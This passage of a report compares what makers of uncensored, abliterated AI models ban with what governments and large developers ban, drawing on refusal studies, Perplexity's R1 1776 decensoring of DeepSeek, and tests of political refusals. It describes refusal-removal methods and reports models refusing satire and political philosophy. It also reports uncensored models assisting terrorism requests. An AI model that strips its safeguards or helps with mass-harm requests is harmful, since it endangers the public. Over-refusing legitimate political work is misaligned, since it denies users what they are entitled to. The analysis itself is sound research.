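| Terrorism | Unknown | Silent | Unknown | Silent | Propaganda tools banned by GitHub |
| Cyberattacks | Unknown | Allowed by some | Allowed by Abliteration for security work | Ransomware banned, other malware advertised | Banned |
| Drugs | Unknown | Silent | Unknown | Trafficking banned | Unknown |
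| Hate speech | Unknown | Silent | Unknown | Silent | Unknown |
| Adult sexual content | Unknown | Allowed | Allowed | Silent | Allowed |
| Political speech | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Silent | Unknown |

No harm is banned in all five columns. CSAM is banned in four, more than any other harm, and the hobbyists don't mention it. The only evidence for a ban on trafficking is one company's test. Of the 55 cells, 18 are unknown.

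The disputed rows cover two kinds of disagreement. People disagree about whether adult pornography or criticism of a government is harmful at all. Hardly anyone disputes that an attack on a hospital's computers is harmful, but people disagree about whether a model should refuse a question that might help with one. A maker who allows questions about hacking may therefore oppose such attacks as much as anyone.

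### What governments and large developers forbid

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* shows what governments and other AI developers prohibited as of 2024. It covers eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 documents from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It sorts the risks in these documents into 314 types and 45 broader categories.

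The company documents were grouped into 13 sets of rules, all of which covered harassment, privacy violations and crime in general. Twelve covered child sexual abuse, and twelve covered sexual content made for money. The rules on commercial sexual content are a clear difference from the uncensored market, where adult sexual content is often the main product. Only Stability AI, which makes image models, specifically mentioned nonconsensual nude images.

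The three governments' AI rules had less in common. The risks that all three covered mainly concerned privacy, discrimination, automated decisions and professional advice, and did not include child sexual abuse, self-harm or violence. Ordinary criminal law already deals with child abuse, so a government can leave it out of its AI rules without tolerating it. Baidu, the only company that did not mention child sexual abuse, still prohibited criminal use in general.

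Some of these policies have changed. OpenAI had already dropped its explicit bans on depicting violence and on military uses by the time of the study, and President Trump revoked the main US order in January 2025. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a ban that covers sexual images, stories and roleplay about anyone under 18. The company closes the accounts of users who try to get such material.

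MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI, has a more general list of 13 hazard categories. *DUAL-Bench* uses 12 of them, including child sexual exploitation, self-harm, "indiscriminate weapons", hate speech and sexual content. None of the 12 is political criticism.

Written rules don't show what models refuse in practice. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals without starting from a fixed list. They wrote the start of a model's answer, as if it had begun listing forbidden subjects, and let the model continue. They had the model write six requests about each subject, and counted the subject as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them. To test the method, they ran it on a model whose safety training data is public, and it found about five-sixths of the 36 subjects in that data.

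Meta's Llama 3.3, a DeepSeek R1 model and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 all refused requests about minors, trafficking, self-harm, weapons, hacking, discrimination and sexual content. Only the DeepSeek model refused requests about drugs. Newer models have replaced all three, but in 2025 their developers' choices were much more alike on crime and violence than on politics.

### Mass-casualty weapons and terrorism

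The US government's testing agreements with the largest AI companies concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Yet none of the makers of uncensored models described so far has a stated rule against helping with weapons that could kill thousands of people. The Gemma comparison also showed that abliteration often removes the original developer's refusals on the subject.

One possible reason is that to kill anyone, an attacker needs materials, equipment and skill as well as instructions. People who run models at home also often argue that the information is already public. That argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a library, because a chatbot can collect scattered information, correct a user's mistakes and answer follow-up questions.

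Makers may also judge harms by how often they come across them. Someone who publishes a popular model often hears from novelists and security testers whose requests the model refused, and will probably never hear from a person planning a nerve gas attack. Governments give more weight to the number of people who could die, even if an attack is very unlikely. Makers and governments could therefore agree on how terrible such an attack would be and still disagree about what a model should refuse.

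The simplest explanation is that nobody made a decision. Abliteration suppresses refusals in general, so keeping the ones about weapons takes extra thought. It is possible, though, since Ilya626's cybersecurity version of Gemma kept nearly all of them.

Terrorism gets slightly more attention, mostly from GitHub and Hugging Face, but their rules do not affect models already downloaded. A downloaded model suits an extremist for the same reasons it suits a privacy-minded hobbyist. It is free, works offline and leaves no records with a company.

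Besides the models in the NCITE demonstration, two uncensored models in another 2026 test complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. There is less evidence about actual use. By July 2026, researchers had recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone got practical help from AI, but that count covers every kind of chatbot. It does not show how many of these people used an uncensored model, or whether they would have failed without one.

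### Self-harm and the autonomy of adults

Self-harm is the only subject besides child sexual abuse that both Nous Research and Abliteration single out. Ilya626 may also have kept refusals about suicide on purpose, but Heretic's default settings target them for removal.

The argument against a ban is that adults may make their own decisions about their lives, even bad ones. None of these makers is known to have made this argument about suicide, but it follows from Hartford's view that his computer should do what he wants. The argument is stronger for suicide than for trafficking, because the person asking is also the person at risk.

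It has two weaknesses. First, many people who consider suicide are in a temporary crisis and may ask for something they would not want a month later. Second, a downloaded model cannot verify its user's age. OpenAI separately forbids exposing minors to graphic self-harm content, but a hobbyist who publishes weights has no practical way to apply such a rule.

People who support the same ban may also want different things from it. When suicide comes up, a model can describe methods, encourage someone to use them, write a novel in which a character dies, or listen to a person who feels desperate. JanitorAI forbids only glorifying or encouraging suicide. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would stop a model from describing methods or encouraging their use, but it could also turn away someone who needed to talk. Nous Research and Abliteration both use the general label "self-harm", so they may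 disagree about which of these replies to block.

### Political speech and R1 1776

Makers are most open about wanting to remove political refusals. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, which the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. It is a version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that could reason as well as much more expensive models but avoided subjects censored in China or repeated the government's position on them. eWeek quotes Perplexity as saying that it could not use R1's abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Perplexity's reasons were therefore commercial as well as political, because a search service is of limited use if it avoids questions about subjects such as Taiwan.

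Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* names only Chinese Communist Party censorship as the target and does not mention refusals on other subjects. To check the result, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 test examples in several languages and had people and AI models judge whether the answers were evasive. It also reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning did not suffer.

Rager and colleagues tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision, it answered the political questions. A compressed copy, which stored each weight less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of political subjects that the full-precision version answered, and would not explain the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Perplexity's own paid service behaved similarly. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the compressed version, while the company had evaluated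 the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The compressed copy also refused requests about minors, trafficking, self-harm, weapons and hacking. The 70B model descends from Llama 3.3, and the two refused almost the same non-political subjects, so these refusals were probably inherited rather than deliberately kept by Perplexity. Its removal of the political refusals does show which ones it considered worth the effort.

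Political refusals can also differ between models from the same developer. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model. V3 censored only about 13% of them.

Western models also refuse some political requests. In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including Japan and the United States, do not. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, although the researchers sent every request from Australia. The table shows the models for which the Board's report gives both figures.

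| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Two Google models differ by 30 percentage points on the restrictive places, so a deliberate company policy is an unlikely explanation. The Board could not determine the cause. A model may have learned from its training text that insulting the Thai king is a crime, and then treated a request to insult him like other requests for help with crimes.

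For political content that depicted or justified violence, the same models refused 94% of requests in permissive places and 92% in restrictive ones. The requests included satire and an explanation of theoretical justifications for violence against an authority, a standard topic in political philosophy courses. The apparent agreement among models can therefore include refusals that many people would consider excessive.

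A larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. The models refused or evaded hate speech, sexual content and generally dangerous requests more often than political or religious ones. Their treatment of political content varied most from place to place. DeepSeek's online service restricted the Chinese-language material on religion almost 20 times as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did.

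Governments also disagree about which political answers are a problem. In the 2024 taxonomy, only the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, had rules against "disrupting social order", a category that includes subverting state authority. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the FTC's concern speculative but thinks the Oversight Board found real censorship. A maker who distrusts both governments has an obvious reason to remove political refusals first.

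### How strong the evidence of agreement is

A ban tells us more when it comes from someone who dislikes bans. A cautious company may block a subject just to avoid bad publicity, so its ban says little about how serious it thinks the harm is. An uncensored maker loses users and reputation by blocking anything, and is likely to do so only for a strong reason. The strength of the evidence can be written as a ratio:

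strength = P(ban | the maker thinks the harm is serious) ÷ P(ban | the maker does not)

To use invented numbers, a cautious company might ban a subject 95% of the time if it thought the harm serious and 60% of the time if it did not. The ratio is about 1.6, so a ban is weak evidence that the company thinks the harm serious. For a maker of uncensored models, the figures might be 30% and 3%. That ratio is 10, so a ban is much stronger evidence. These numbers help show how each objection affects the argument.

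Legal pressure raises the lower figure. If an image-generation company that doesn't care about the harm would still block sexual images of children 80% of the time, because it fears prosecution or losing its bank, the ratio falls to about 1.2. This affects the largest group of bans in the table. Venice's block on children in adult image models is therefore weaker evidence that the company cares about the harm than Nous Research's three exceptions, which no law required.

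Copying reduces the number of separate decisions. Three independent bans with a ratio of 10 each would have a combined ratio of 1,000, but if two of the makers copied the third, the combined ratio would be about 10. Abliteration and Nous Research could both have taken their bans on child abuse and self-harm from a standard industry list, such as the one from MLCommons. They would still have had to choose which harms to block, since that list also includes weapons and hate speech, and Abliteration is not known to block either.

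The makers who ban nothing are even less independent of one another. 10a Labs found that Heretic produced 54% of new original uncensored models in the first quarter of 2026, so hundreds of models without bans may reflect one programmer's default settings. The Dolphin family powers 30% of the 1,643 applications in the census, and Venice offers both a Dolphin model and one made with Heretic. Counting each of these as a separate decision against bans would greatly overstate how many makers oppose them.

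A missing ban is only weak evidence about whether a maker thinks a harm is serious. With the invented figures for an uncensored maker, the chance of finding no ban is 70% if the maker thinks the harm is serious and 97% if not. The ratio is about 0.7, so a missing ban should only slightly lower anyone's estimate that the maker thinks the harm is serious. Hartford's model cards do not mention trafficking, but he never said he approved of helping traffickers. The omission still matters to victims, because the model may answer a trafficker's question whatever Hartford thinks.

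Sampling bias is the hardest problem to correct. The known views come mostly from makers who publish technical reports or talk to journalists, and these makers have a reputation to protect. Little is known about what the many makers who published a single model would forbid, and people who make or sell models for CSAM have strong reasons to stay hidden. The bans therefore suggest agreement among people willing to defend their choices in public, a much smaller group than everyone who makes or sells these models.

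After these corrections, the best evidence of an agreed harm concerns sexual text about children. Nous Research and Abliteration both single out child abuse in text, where US law is less strict than for images, and AI Dungeon built a filter mainly to block it. Even so, one founder openly defended allowing such text. Self-harm has two clear cases and a possible third. The only case for trafficking is Nous Research, so it is too early to call trafficking an agreed harm among makers of uncensored models, even though almost everyone outside this market would condemn it.

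### Where makers might be drawing the line

Makers rarely explain why they stop where they do, but several principles would produce roughly the pattern in the table.

The makers may be aiming to block harm to identifiable victims. That would explain why they ban sexual images of real people and material showing a real child, but accept political satire and sex between invented adults. It would not explain why AI Dungeon and OpenAI also block such material about an invented child in a story. Nor would it explain why several makers allow requests to break into a particular company's network, since the company is an identifiable victim.

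Another possibility is that makers block whatever does harm as soon as it exists. A fake nude humiliates the person in it without anyone acting on it, and a message urging a desperate person to commit suicide can do damage when that person reads it. Malware, drug recipes and weapon designs do harm only if someone uses them, and makers who think like Voorhees hold that person responsible. This explains well why makers treat images and instructions differently. It does not explain Nous Research's exception for trafficking, since advice to a trafficker is harmless until the trafficker uses it. Nor does it explain why none of the uncensored models described here has a known ban on hate speech, which can hurt people directly.

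The remaining principle is to block requests that have no legitimate use. Ilya626, who "saw no useful application" for several categories, came close to saying this. The principle explains why hacking stays available, since companies pay people to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. It also explains why trafficking is blocked, provided that the ban covers help for traffickers and not questions from a social worker or a novelist. It explains the treatment of mass-casualty weapons less well. Hardly any customer has a lawful need for complete instructions for making a nerve agent at home, so a maker who applied the principle consistently would block them before almost anything else.
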